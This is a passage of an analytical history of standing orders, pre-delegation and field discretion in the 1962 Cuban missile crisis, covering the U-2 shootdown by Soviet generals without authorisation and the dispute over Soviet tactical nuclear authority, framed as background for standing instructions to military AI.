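# Standing orders in the Cuban missile crisis and standing instructions for military AI

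## What is a standing order, and who commanded whom in October 1962?

A standing order is an instruction that a military issues in advance and keeps in force until someone changes it. Armed forces need such orders because no government can decide on every shot at the moment of firing. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the crews of ships, aircraft, missile batteries and submarines on both sides acted under orders that predated the crisis or came from people far from the scene. Neither President John F. Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a war. Michael Dobbs, whose history of the crisis draws on archives and interviews with veterans of both sides, argued that the danger came less from what the two men wanted than from events that neither could fully control.

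The crisis is therefore a good case for studying whether a rule issued in advance can produce an act that its issuer does not want. The question arises in a new form now that militaries give autonomous AI systems instructions in advance. To answer it for 1962, we need to know what a standing order is and who in Washington and Moscow could change one.

### Rules and what leaders want from them

NATO's glossary of military terms, *AAP-6* (2004), defines a standing order as "a promulgated order which remains in force until amended or cancelled", a definition that dates from 1968. For example, a sentry with orders to challenge anyone who approaches the gate after dark does so every night until an officer withdraws the order. A standing order needs no renewal, so it stays in force even when everyone has forgotten it or nobody can get a message through to cancel it. As used here, the term also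 implies a trigger, a stated situation in which the unit must take a certain action.

*Rules of engagement* are standing orders on when a unit may use force, against whom and with what weapons. They might, for example, allow a patrol plane's crew to return fire but never to open it. *Pre-delegation* goes further by giving a subordinate advance authority to make a decision, usually to use a weapon, that would otherwise need a superior's approval at the time. In late 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. *Field discretion* is the judgment that a local commander exercises when orders are ambiguous, are out of date or do not cover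 the situation, as when a captain with orders to stop cargo ships meets a passenger liner.

Whether an order has misfired depends on whose wishes count. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. For the captain of a destroyer off Cuba in 1962, the principal was ultimately Kennedy. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, objects that who is principal and who is agent is a normative question, which institutions can settle in several ways at once. His objection has some force, since many American officers of the time thought they knew better than any civilian when to use nuclear weapons. But officially, the principal in both the United States and the Soviet Union was the political leader.

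*Intent* is what the principal wants done in the actual situation, which may differ from what the issued rule prescribes. Suppose engineers have orders to blow up a bridge at dawn, and the enemy surrenders at midnight. The engineers are still under those orders, although their government would now like to keep the bridge.

Intent is much harder to establish than a rule, because people seldom write it down. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a study of the American navy, set a demanding test for showing that forces had diverged from policy. The historian has to show that officers on the scene made different decisions from those the political leaders would have made in their place. Kennedy's broad aims, to get the missiles out of Cuba and to avoid a nuclear war, are clear enough. Yet Bouchard also found that the president's advisers examined military options in great detail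 but rarely planned beyond the next step. On some points, Kennedy had probably not yet formed an intent for any officer to follow.

### The crisis in brief

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to station medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, hoping to narrow the large American lead in nuclear weapons. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated that American forces had about 3,500 usable nuclear weapons when the confrontation was at its height, while Soviet forces had perhaps 300 to 500. The Soviet shipments also included roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against forces in the field or at sea rather than cities. According to Glaeser, Washington knew almost nothing about these tactical weapons.

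On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed missile sites at San Cristóbal in western Cuba. Kennedy received the evidence on the morning of 16 October and called in the group of advisers that became known as the ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. He met with it throughout the crisis and taped part of its discussions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, favoured heavy bombing followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade against weapons shipments only, and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. According to the Navy Department Library's report *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara approved the rules for the quarantine at ten in the evening on 21 October. Kennedy announced it on television the next day, and it took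 effect on 24 October. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the missile sites continued.

On the evening of Friday 26 October, Washington received a long message from Khrushchev offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the morning of Saturday 27 October, Moscow publicly added a second condition, that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba, a second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface with a nuclear torpedo aboard. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the Attorney General, to the Soviet ambassador. According to The Naval Review, Robert Kennedy offered both the pledge not to invade and the secret removal of the missiles in Turkey, and warned that the United States would attack the sites in Cuba if the missiles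 there stayed. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

### The American chain of command

Under a 1958 reorganisation, orders were to go from the president to the Secretary of Defense, and from him directly to the commander responsible for a region or a type of force. The Joint Chiefs were to advise, and to act for the Secretary when asked. Bouchard shows that in October 1962 the orders passed through more people. McNamara gave them to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Taylor passed them to Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, who had been the Joint Chiefs' agent for Cuban operations since 19 October. Anderson, who did much of the planning himself, issued orders to Admiral Robert Dennison, the Atlantic commander in Norfolk, Virginia. Dennison commanded the task forces, including Vice Admiral Alfred Ward's blockade force.

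Several activities ran outside this line of command. The Joint Chiefs controlled the reconnaissance flights over Cuba and the alert of the Strategic Air Command, which held the nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. A separate headquarters, the Continental Air Defense Command, ran the air defence of the United States. So anyone who wanted all American forces to follow a new policy had to go through several headquarters, each with its own standing orders.

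After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Kennedy was determined to keep military moves under his own control. He had also read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how Europe's leaders lost control of events in 1914. Records published by the National Security Archive (2012) show that senior Pentagon civilians worked around the clock to keep military operations from accidentally setting off a clash. Kennedy wanted the officer in charge of reconnaissance missions to be reachable by telephone within three rings at all times.

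In Bouchard's judgment, the president and McNamara were trying to exercise central control through a system built for delegation. The navy usually gave a commander an objective and general guidelines, then left him alone. McNamara had not worked out any other procedure with the officers beforehand, and his staff did not know how to talk on a military radio net. White House stations disrupted Dennison's command circuits so badly that he ordered all the Washington stations off them. Much of this comes from the recollections of naval officers, who disliked McNamara and had reason to remember the interference. Anderson's testimony is harder to discount because it goes against his own interest. He conceded afterwards that the joint command centre would have been a better place to run the operation than the navy's own plotting room, which he had insisted on using at the time.

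### The Soviet chain of command

The Soviet chain of command to Cuba was short. Khrushchev gave his decisions to the Defence Minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, who sent orders to General Issa Pliyev, the commander of some 40,000 Soviet troops on the island. One of these orders survives as the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses code names for the two men. On 27 October Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev was not to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. He listed missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and aircraft, and told Pliyev to acknowledge receipt. The word "confirm" suggests the ban was already standing. Malinovsky evidently thought it worth repeating when the danger rose, and he could repeat it only because the link to Pliyev still worked.

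The captains of the four diesel submarines that the Soviet navy sent towards Cuba were under Moscow's command, not Pliyev's. Moscow sent their orders by radio, and they could not always receive them.

### How long messages took, and where contact failed

The American photographs took about two days to reach the president. The U-2 took them on 14 October, analysts worked on the film the next day, senior officials heard the results between eight and ten that evening, and Kennedy saw the evidence at nine the following morning.

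The White House and the Kremlin had no direct line. Washington sent the text of Kennedy's speech to its embassy in Moscow a day ahead so that diplomats could hand it over one hour before he spoke. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, on the website JFK: The Last Speech, Khrushchev feared an imminent invasion, so on 27 October Moscow broadcast his new proposal by radio at five in the afternoon, local time, instead of waiting for translation and telegraph. Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev is marked 16.30 on the same day, with no time of receipt.

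Contact failed most completely with the submarines, which could hardly receive radio while submerged. The US navy had planned to signal to them with practice depth charges, which are weaker than real ones, and as a precaution the United States sent Moscow a description of the signals some days before 27 October. Glaeser thinks it highly unlikely that the description reached the captains. In Cuba, contact failed within the local command, where Moscow's link across the Atlantic could not help. Pliyev was ill on the morning of 27 October, and his deputies could not reach him when they wanted a decision.

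These failures were more dangerous because neither leader allowed for them on the other side. Glaeser shows that each leader knew something of his own difficulties but still took whatever the opposing forces did as a deliberate move by their leader.

### Why militaries issue orders in advance

Despite these risks, a government cannot decide everything itself as events unfold, because an attack may leave no time to ask, communications may fail, and the people whom a commander would ask may be dead. All three problems shaped the nuclear instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the situations they covered, including a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. If the president was out of reach in such a situation,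 a handful of top commanders, including those of the Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic, could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. A massive conventional attack could be enough. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* preserves part of the wording for the Strategic Air Command: a nuclear attack must "in fact" have occurred, officers must have authenticated it by procedures that the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible. The actions that the commander could then take are still secret.

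Eisenhower understood that a commander could follow such wording and still do something he would have hated. He tightened the drafts himself and asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text. This was a sensible way to convey his intent along with the rule, but by October 1962 he had been out of office for twenty-one months. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had warned the new president in January 1961 that, because of these "decisions-in-advance," a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war. Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they were in force throughout the crisis.

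In January 1963 McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. According to the National Security Archive, fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended an updated version of the instructions to President Lyndon Johnson, who approved it in basically the same form. Without such instructions, a single attack on Washington might still have left nobody with the authority to respond.

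Glaeser distinguishes the authority to fire from the physical ability to fire, which often has to pass to the crew much earlier. A bomber crew has that ability from the moment it leaves base, and the Soviet submarine crews had it essentially from the day they left port. After that, an order to wait for permission restrained the crews only if they were willing to obey it.

### Three patterns

An order written in advance and a leader's intent can part company in more than one way, and the remedy for one failure may aggravate another. Stricter obedience would prevent some unauthorised shots. It would also make it likelier that officers carry out an obsolete or mistaken order to the letter. Three patterns recur in the events of 1962:

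1. *A rule carried out after the leader's aims have changed.* The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October was on a flight towards the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The air force had scheduled the mission in advance, and it went ahead although Kennedy was by then trying to avoid anything that might look like the prelude to an attack.
2. *A rule broken against the leader's wishes.* Pliyev had ordered his forces not to act without his explicit confirmation. His deputies had the U-2 over Cuba shot down without it.
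3. *Discretion used in a way that served the leader's wishes.* Aboard B-59, a senior officer who happened to be travelling with the boat persuaded its exhausted captain not to use the nuclear torpedo. Glaeser places beside this a story from an American missile site on Okinawa, where a local commander reportedly doubted an apparent launch order because it did not fit the current alert level, and asked his superiors to confirm it. They rescinded it. That story rests on oral accounts alone, and historians have yet to find a document that corroborates it.

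## Why was an American U-2 shot down against Moscow's wishes?

The usual account of the downing of Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, as plain disobedience, is mostly right. In that account, General Pliyev had kept the decision to fire for himself and Moscow wanted no incident that day, but his deputies fired anyway. Moscow's own orders were looser than this suggests, however, and at least one Soviet officer who took part remembered them as unclear. Establishing what exactly anyone disobeyed therefore requires a detailed look at that morning.

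### From the radars to the launch

On the evening of 26 October, Fidel Castro visited the Soviet headquarters at El Chico, near Havana. According to the National Security Archive (2008), which published documents behind Dobbs's history, he persuaded the generals to switch on their air-defence radars, arguing that they could not stay blind with an American attack on the way. The radars had been largely silent until then. Wayne Whitten, a retired Marine colonel and electronic warfare specialist, writes on the website Station HYPO that American aircrews listening for them had heard nothing for days. Shortly after midnight, the USS Oxford, an American listening ship in the Florida Strait, began picking up the long-range radars that find targets for the missile batteries. A message reporting them went out at 2:43 a.m.

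The Strategic Air Command sent Anderson anyway. He took off from Florida at 9:10. According to the times Malinovsky later gave Khrushchev, Anderson entered Cuban airspace at 17:00 Moscow time, as Moscow was broadcasting Khrushchev's new proposal, and flew over the island for an hour and twenty-one minutes. He flew south-east over Camagüey, passed Guantánamo, turned back near the island's eastern tip and headed for the northern coast. Soviet operators tracked him all the way as "target 33".

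Overnight, a Soviet unit armed with nuclear cruise missiles had moved to a launch position fifteen miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo, and Anderson flew over the position with his cameras running. In Whitten's view, the Soviet air-defence commander believed, correctly, that the Americans did not yet know about these missiles and would find them on Anderson's film.

That commander was Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko. Major General Leonid Garbuz, a deputy commander of the Soviet forces in Cuba, was with him at the command post. In Michael Tougias's account for HistoryNet, Grechko said their "guest" had been overhead for more than an hour and proposed shooting the plane down. The two men telephoned Pliyev's headquarters, where an aide told them he was unavailable. They called again as the aircraft turned for home, and still nobody could find him. Garbuz later recalled that they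 had tried several times to reach Pliyev and said there was no time to get through to Moscow. He and Grechko knew that Pliyev had more than once asked Malinovsky for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Grechko thought briefly and then said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves."

The order went to the air-defence headquarters in Camagüey, and from there to a missile site near Banes, on the north-east coast. The 507th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment fired two missiles. At least one exploded close to the aircraft, and a fragment pierced Anderson's pressure suit, probably killing him at once.

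Accounts differ on how far the two generals shared the decision. Garbuz described it as joint, while Klein, writing for History.com, says Grechko gave the order himself. Garbuz was speaking long after the event and bore some of the blame for it, so he had reason to emphasize the telephone calls. But neither account attributes the order to Pliyev, Moscow or Castro.

### What the orders allowed

Soviet crews needed to know when they could fire and who could order it, and Moscow had addressed the first question. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, reports that the rules of engagement barred Soviet troops in Cuba from shooting down American aircraft that were not attacking. His source was a cable from Malinovsky to Pliyev that a Russian military newspaper cited in 1992, and he noted that the General Staff's archive held more elaborate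 rules.

Moscow had also approved a general defence of the island in advance. Late on 22 October Malinovsky telegraphed Pliyev that the Americans on manoeuvres in the Caribbean might land in Cuba. He told Pliyev to raise combat readiness urgently and to repel the enemy together with the Cuban army, using all Soviet units except the nuclear forces, which he referred to as the weapons of "Statsenko" and the "cargo" of "Beloborodov". The order therefore covered the anti-aircraft regiments, and Grechko's batteries had Moscow's permission to fire if the Americans attacked. On 26 October Pliyev sent Moscow a further telegram about air defence against possible American strikes.

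On a plain reading, none of this covered a single aircraft taking photographs. But it is hard to tell when an attack has begun. Glaeser points out that air-defence crews had long rehearsed for bombers to follow reconnaissance aircraft. A crew that waits for the bombers may lose its radar before it can fire. The Soviet and Cuban forces had also spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion, and American jets were crossing the island at low level that day while Cuban gunners shot at them. According to HistoryNet, some Soviet commanders thought an order to hold fire unless attacked left them some leeway if they sensed an attack coming during the overflights. Colonel Grigory Danilevich, the political officer at Camagüey, said afterwards that the authorisation to use the missiles "was not a clear one".

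Pliyev's instruction to wait for his confirmation left much less doubt about who could give the order, but it seems not to have provided for his absence. He was ill and his troops expected to be bombed, yet none of these accounts mentions an officer he had named to decide in his place.

### What Malinovsky wrote the next day

Malinovsky reported the incident to Khrushchev at 10:45 on 28 October, some sixteen hours after the missiles hit. Malinovsky (1962), in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, gave the aircraft's route and height, the number of missiles and the regiment that fired them. He wrote that the regiment had shot the aircraft down to keep the United States from getting the photographs. He did not say who had given the order or whether anyone had broken a rule, and he did not claim that the crews thought the flight was the start of an attack.

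According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, the Russian Defence Ministry declassified its copy of Malinovsky's report in May 2022. Historians already knew the text from another copy, which the American scholar Raymond Garthoff had translated as *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*. Both translations give the same reason for the shootdown. A top-secret report written within a day is better evidence of motive than a general's memories, but Malinovsky was explaining an awkward event to his superior and had some interest in making it look purposeful.

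His message to Pliyev went out at 16:00 the same day. Malinovsky's only reprimand was that Pliyev had been "too hasty" in shooting down the aircraft, because an agreement was emerging that would peacefully avert an attack on Cuba. In the next paragraph he ordered Pliyev to start dismantling the medium-range missiles. That day, the commander of the Soviet air-defence unit congratulated his men in person on their success.

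When an officer breaks a firm prohibition, his superior normally mentions the prohibition, but Malinovsky complained only about the timing, as if the same shot might have been acceptable on another day. He also wrote as if Pliyev himself had made the decision, perhaps because he did not yet know what had happened at El Chico or because he held the commander responsible for his staff. If he did think that Pliyev had decided, his mildness is not evidence of how seriously the Soviet army took Pliyev's own order to wait for confirmation. It bears only on Moscow's rule about attacking aircraft, and it suggests that Malinovsky thought this rule left a commander some discretion.

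That inference is not strong, since Malinovsky had other reasons to be lenient with Pliyev. He needed Pliyev to carry out a humiliating withdrawal immediately. Kramer notes that Pliyev owed his post to a long, close friendship with both Malinovsky and Khrushchev. And if Garbuz is right about the unanswered requests, Malinovsky had missed several chances to settle the matter himself.

In a further telegram at 18:30, Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep his fighters on the ground to avoid collisions with American reconnaissance aircraft. He said this was in addition to "the order not to use S-75s", the type of missile that had killed Anderson. It is uncertain when Moscow issued that order. Malinovsky probably issued it after the shootdown, because "too hasty" would be a very odd description of a direct breach of an order already in force. As he phrased it, the ban made no exception for aircraft carrying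 out an attack, so nobody on the island had to judge what counted as an attack. Moscow could evidently write an unmistakable order when it wanted to, as Malinovsky had done the day before with the ban on nuclear weapons.

### Did the generals break the rule or misread it?

A rival reading is that the orders were ambiguous and Grechko and Garbuz interpreted them in good faith, so nobody disobeyed. This reading has some support, because their fear of an attack was well founded. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record that the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba by 29 October at the latest. In the ExComm's summary record, published by the JFK Library, General Taylor explains that intensive air surveillance had to continue if American forces were to be ready to invade that Monday. The flights over Cuba were partly preparation for an attack that Kennedy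 might well have ordered.

But the generals seem to have understood that preparing an attack was different from carrying one out. Pliyev had asked Moscow several times for permission to shoot down spy planes. He would hardly have done so if he thought his orders already allowed it, and his deputies knew he had asked. They tried to reach him before they fired, which would have made little sense if they believed the decision was theirs. Tougias writes that they agreed they had the authority, but he also quotes Grechko talking a few minutes later of taking responsibility themselves, which people do not usually do when their orders permit the action.

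Grechko and Garbuz's motive also makes it less likely that they misread the rule. By his own account, Garbuz argued that the Americans had uncovered the Soviet missile positions and that the information must not reach the Pentagon. Malinovsky gave Khrushchev essentially the same reason. An officer who thought the U-2 was leading an air raid would have worried about the aircraft behind it. Grechko and Garbuz had watched it for over an hour with no bombers in sight, and they feared that it would get home. Keeping target photographs from an enemy who is about to bomb can fairly be called self-defence in military terms, but the rule did not allow them to shoot down a plane for that reason.

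The order was ambiguous about when Soviet crews could fire but clear about who could decide, and the deputies knowingly broke it. The shootdown therefore belongs with the cases in which a subordinate breaks a rule against the leader's wishes, although the evidence of those wishes does not quite meet Bouchard's test. Malinovsky's "too hasty" comment implies that Moscow would have decided differently. He had also ordered Pliyev on 27 October to stop all work on the missile sites because Pliyev was "aggravating the United Nations", which suggests that Moscow wanted quiet that day.

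Even this order was muddled. After telling Pliyev to stop all work, Malinovsky added that he should camouflage everything carefully and work only at night. A general in Cuba could reasonably conclude that Moscow still cared a great deal about secrecy, which Grechko and Garbuz thought they were protecting. They had little chance of knowing about the emerging agreement on which Malinovsky based his reprimand, because Moscow had made its offer public only as Anderson was entering Cuban airspace. If they had followed the rule, they would have acted in line with Khrushchev's aims without needing to know about the negotiations. Once they set it aside, they had to guess at those aims from a headquarters where everyone expected to be bombed.

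Malinovsky's failure to answer Pliyev contributed to the shootdown. Pliyev's deputies could take the silence as a refusal, which left the old rule in force, or as a sign that Moscow had no firm view. Garbuz seems to have remembered it as evidence that Pliyev would have approved. A one-line reply forbidding any shot at a reconnaissance aircraft would have ruled out that interpretation, but Moscow sent a similar message only after Anderson was dead.

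### How Washington read the shot

Khrushchev did not decide to shoot down the U-2, but almost everyone in Washington thought the Kremlin had. When McNamara told the ExComm that the plane was down, Kennedy called it "much of an escalation by them". American officials believed that Cubans manned the ordinary anti-aircraft guns on the island and that Soviet crews manned the missile batteries. They correctly inferred that a Soviet crew had fired the missile, and assumed that Khrushchev had chosen to do it.

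The attack looked like part of a single policy of increasing the pressure. Khrushchev had added a demand about Turkey that same morning. The radars had come on together during the night, as if on orders from above, although Castro had persuaded the local generals to turn them on. According to Glaeser, many of Kennedy's advisers concluded that the attack cancelled Khrushchev's earlier signals that he was ready to negotiate.

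Kramer writes that nobody in Moscow was quite sure what had happened either, and that Khrushchev and most others wrongly believed Castro had ordered the Soviet troops to fire. Malinovsky's note would not have corrected that belief, since it identified the regiment but not who gave the order.

A mistake of this kind is dangerous even if nobody fires a second shot. Governments in a crisis infer what their opponent wants from what his forces do, and they use threats and reprisals to change his mind. Neither works if he did not choose the act. Washington was judging Khrushchev's willingness to settle by something he had not decided, and then threatened him because of it. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported Robert Kennedy telling him that night that the American military was demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire,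 and that the government would have to do it. Khrushchev could respond to such a threat only if he controlled his own batteries, which he had failed to do that morning.

The planned reprisal would have made matters worse. Before the shootdown, Kennedy and McNamara had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, eight American aircraft would destroy the site responsible within two hours, and that if it happened again, American aircraft would destroy every such site in Cuba. Kennedy held back on 27 October. If he had gone ahead, American aircraft would have attacked Soviet troops, and Moscow's rules allowed those troops to fire if attacked. Soviet crews could then have kept shooting without disobeying Moscow, and both sides would have been following orders in a fight that neither leader had chosen to start.

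The shootdown may also have helped end the crisis. Khrushchev's son Sergei told Tougias that it affected his father profoundly, because Khrushchev feared, as Kennedy did, that a single incident could make them lose control of events. A son's recollection decades later is weak evidence of his father's motives, and Khrushchev had many other reasons to settle, but he did accept Kennedy's terms the next day.

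## Could Soviet commanders use nuclear weapons without asking Moscow?

The missiles that killed Major Anderson carried conventional warheads. Pliyev's army also had nuclear weapons for fighting off an invasion, and deputies willing to fire an anti-aircraft missile without permission might have done the same with a nuclear one once American troops had landed. By the afternoon of 27 October, Moscow had forbidden the use of nuclear weapons without its permission. What Moscow had allowed before then is still disputed, and the orders to the submarine captains are even less certain. But the men who held the tactical weapons, on the island and at sea, could probably have fired them with or without permission.

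### Moscow's orders to Pliyev

The plan the Soviet leadership approved in June 1962 gave the troops in Cuba eighty nuclear warheads for FKR cruise missiles, which could fly about 180 kilometres. In September Khrushchev added twelve warheads for Luna rockets and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft, but rejected a proposal to send eighteen short-range ballistic missiles too. The National Security Archive (2013), which published translations of the main orders about these weapons, counts 98 tactical nuclear weapons on the island. According to Glaeser, the American plan called for six days of bombing before any landing. By the end of the bombing, Pliyev might have had no working link to Moscow to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons.

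Kramer reports that Khrushchev at first considered putting Castro in direct command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Lunas and the Il-28s, and keeping only the longer-range missiles under Moscow, but gave up the idea. On 8 September the Defence Ministry drafted a more modest order to Pliyev, for Malinovsky and the chief of the General Staff to sign. The draft let Pliyev decide for himself whether to use the tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow. Kramer adds the condition that all other means of defence had proved insufficient. Eisenhower had approved much the same kind of pre-delegation for American commanders.

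Malinovsky never signed the draft. Kramer says he declined to, while the National Security Archive suspects that he favoured it but that Khrushchev had not approved it. The difference matters for what Malinovsky might have told his generals in private, but on either account Pliyev entered the crisis without signed authority.

Malinovsky's order of 22 October to repel any invasion excluded the nuclear forces. The exception was almost certainly deliberate, because the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had considered using tactical weapons against a landing when it met that day. Four days later Pliyev asked Moscow to relax the rule. According to Kramer, Pliyev's cable apparently said that Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike, and that he had therefore decided to move the warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order the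 tactical missiles ready for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow refused both requests.

The telegram of 27 October, in which Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed the ban on nuclear use without Moscow's orders, looks like part of that refusal. It refers to a numbered message, as a reply would. The September draft would have authorized Pliyev to fire if he lost contact with Moscow. The telegram made no such exception, so without contact he would have had no lawful way to fire.

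In 1995, Kramer dated the "categorical" prohibitions to 22 and 25 October, but those dates do not fit the telegrams now known. The telegram of the 22nd excludes the nuclear forces from the fighting but does not explicitly ban the use of nuclear weapons. The one the National Security Archive lists for the 25th concerns a ship carrying warheads for the longer-range missiles. The word "categorically" appears in the telegram of the 27th, which a Russian archive released only in 2002. Kramer may have meant another cable, or his dates may be slightly off. If his dates are off, Pliyev went five days without an order explicitly forbidding him to use nuclear weapons, though his existing order excluded them from the fighting.

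### Gribkov's claim

Hardly anyone in the West knew that these weapons had been in Cuba until January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the Soviet deployment, disclosed it at a conference of American, Soviet and Cuban veterans in Havana. He said Moscow had authorised commanders to use the weapons against an American landing, and he produced the September draft as evidence. The draft turned out to be unsigned. The claim then rested on accounts from Gribkov and other Soviet participants that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba.

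The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a former aide to Kennedy, repeated the claim in an account of the conference. A letter writer in The New York Review of Books disagreed with him and noted that such claims, if accurate, were enormously important. Kramer made the case against Gribkov the following year, and James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch, who specialised in questioning the crisis's surviving participants together, answered him. Hershberg (1993) published both sides in *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)*. In their title, the three men asked how there could be revisionism "in the absence of orthodoxy". They had a point, since Western scholars had known about the weapons for less than two years and could hardly have settled on a view of who controlled them.

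In 1995 Kramer stated without qualification that Pliyev never had authority during the crisis to order the use of either medium-range or tactical missiles. He had good evidence, since Malinovsky had not signed the draft, Pliyev had asked for more authority on 26 October, and Moscow had refused. On Gribkov's side, several commanders testified that they received the instruction orally. The National Security Archive also infers from the sharp ban on nuclear use in Moscow's telegram of 27 October that Moscow presumably feared the men in Cuba thought they were allowed to use nuclear weapons.

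That inference is weaker than it looks, because Pliyev had just asked for more freedom, and Moscow would naturally have refused sharply whatever he had believed before. But Kramer's best evidence is also inconclusive. The authority Gribkov described applied to an invasion, and in the September draft it applied only if Pliyev could not reach Moscow. On 26 October no invasion had begun and Pliyev could reach Moscow. A general with that conditional authority would still have had to ask before preparing his missiles, so Pliyev's asking does not show that he lacked it.

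An oral instruction leaves no signed record, and the men who remember this one had an interest in showing that they had not been planning to act without orders. More recently, opinion seems to have moved towards Kramer. Current (2023) quotes an article by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who think it clear that the troops in Cuba had no advance authority to launch nuclear missiles at the United States, and doubtful that they had it for the shorter-range weapons. "Doubtful" seems about right for the weeks before 22 October. After the telegram of the 27th, there is little doubt that the troops lacked advance authority, provided that the telegram reached Pliyev and he passed it on.

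### What it would have taken to fire

Commanders' ability to fire, unlike their authority to do so, depended on who had the warhead, the missile and the trained crew, and on whether anything physically stopped those people from putting the three together.

In Cuba the Soviet army kept the warheads apart from the missiles, and in Kramer's account Pliyev could not order the warheads' release on his own authority. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the nuclear arsenal on the island, writes in a memoir published by the National Security Archive that special support troops under a central directorate of the Defence Ministry assembled, maintained and transported them. So a missile regiment that wanted to fire without permission would first have had to get a warhead from troops who answered to a different superior. Kramer thinks this would have been difficult, because it required help from troops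 all along the chain of command. But he found no technical barrier, such as a lock that opens only with a code from Moscow, that would have stopped a launch if enough people had agreed to break the rule.

The evidence conflicts on whether commanders could have launched the medium- and intermediate-range missiles on their own. The National Security Archive says that, to the best of its knowledge, they needed codes from Moscow. Kramer wrote that the nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards, and made no exception for these missiles. Both agree that a local commander could have fired the tactical weapons.

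Warheads were also being moved closer to their missiles. Support troops spent the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October unloading more tactical warheads from the ship *Aleksandrovsk*. The cruise missile unit near Guantánamo had moved to its launch position. Pliyev had wanted to bring warheads forward on the 26th. None of this gave anyone permission to fire, but each step meant that an angry or frightened officer would need less time and fewer people to launch.

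The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet troops would almost certainly have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an American landing. Nobody can test this conclusion, and it assumes mass disobedience if the ban of 27 October had reached the units. The shooting down of the U-2 makes it more believable, because Pliyev's deputies broke a clear rule that morning even though they weren't being bombed. But they only had to telephone a battery that already had its missiles on the launchers. Many more people would have had to agree to fire a nuclear weapon, though after six days of bombing they might well have done so.

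American photographs had shown Luna launchers by 25 October, but the invasion's planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads for them were on the island. Analysts took the FKR cruise missiles for conventional coastal defence weapons. McNamara was shocked when he learned otherwise at the Havana conference thirty years later.

Moscow meant to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba even after it agreed to withdraw the missiles. Around 5 November Malinovsky told Pliyev that the warheads would probably stay under his control, and Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister whom Khrushchev had sent to calm Castro, proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow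 could not control its ally. He told the Cubans that an "unpublished law", which he had most likely invented, forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons. The last warheads left on 1 December.

### What the submarine captains had been told

Malinovsky's ban did not mention torpedoes, because Pliyev did not command the submarines. The four diesel boats, which NATO called Foxtrots, had left the Kola peninsula in the Soviet far north on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo with a yield of about fifteen kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US navy knew that the submarines were coming but not that they had these weapons.

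There are three versions of the rule for using them. The first appears in conference material that the National Security Archive prepared in 2002 and Daily Kos (2003) reprinted. It mentions orders that allowed a captain to use the torpedo if an attack had "hulled" the submarine, or made a hole in it. The National Security Archive (2012) later described these as oral instructions that covered a hole above or below the waterline.

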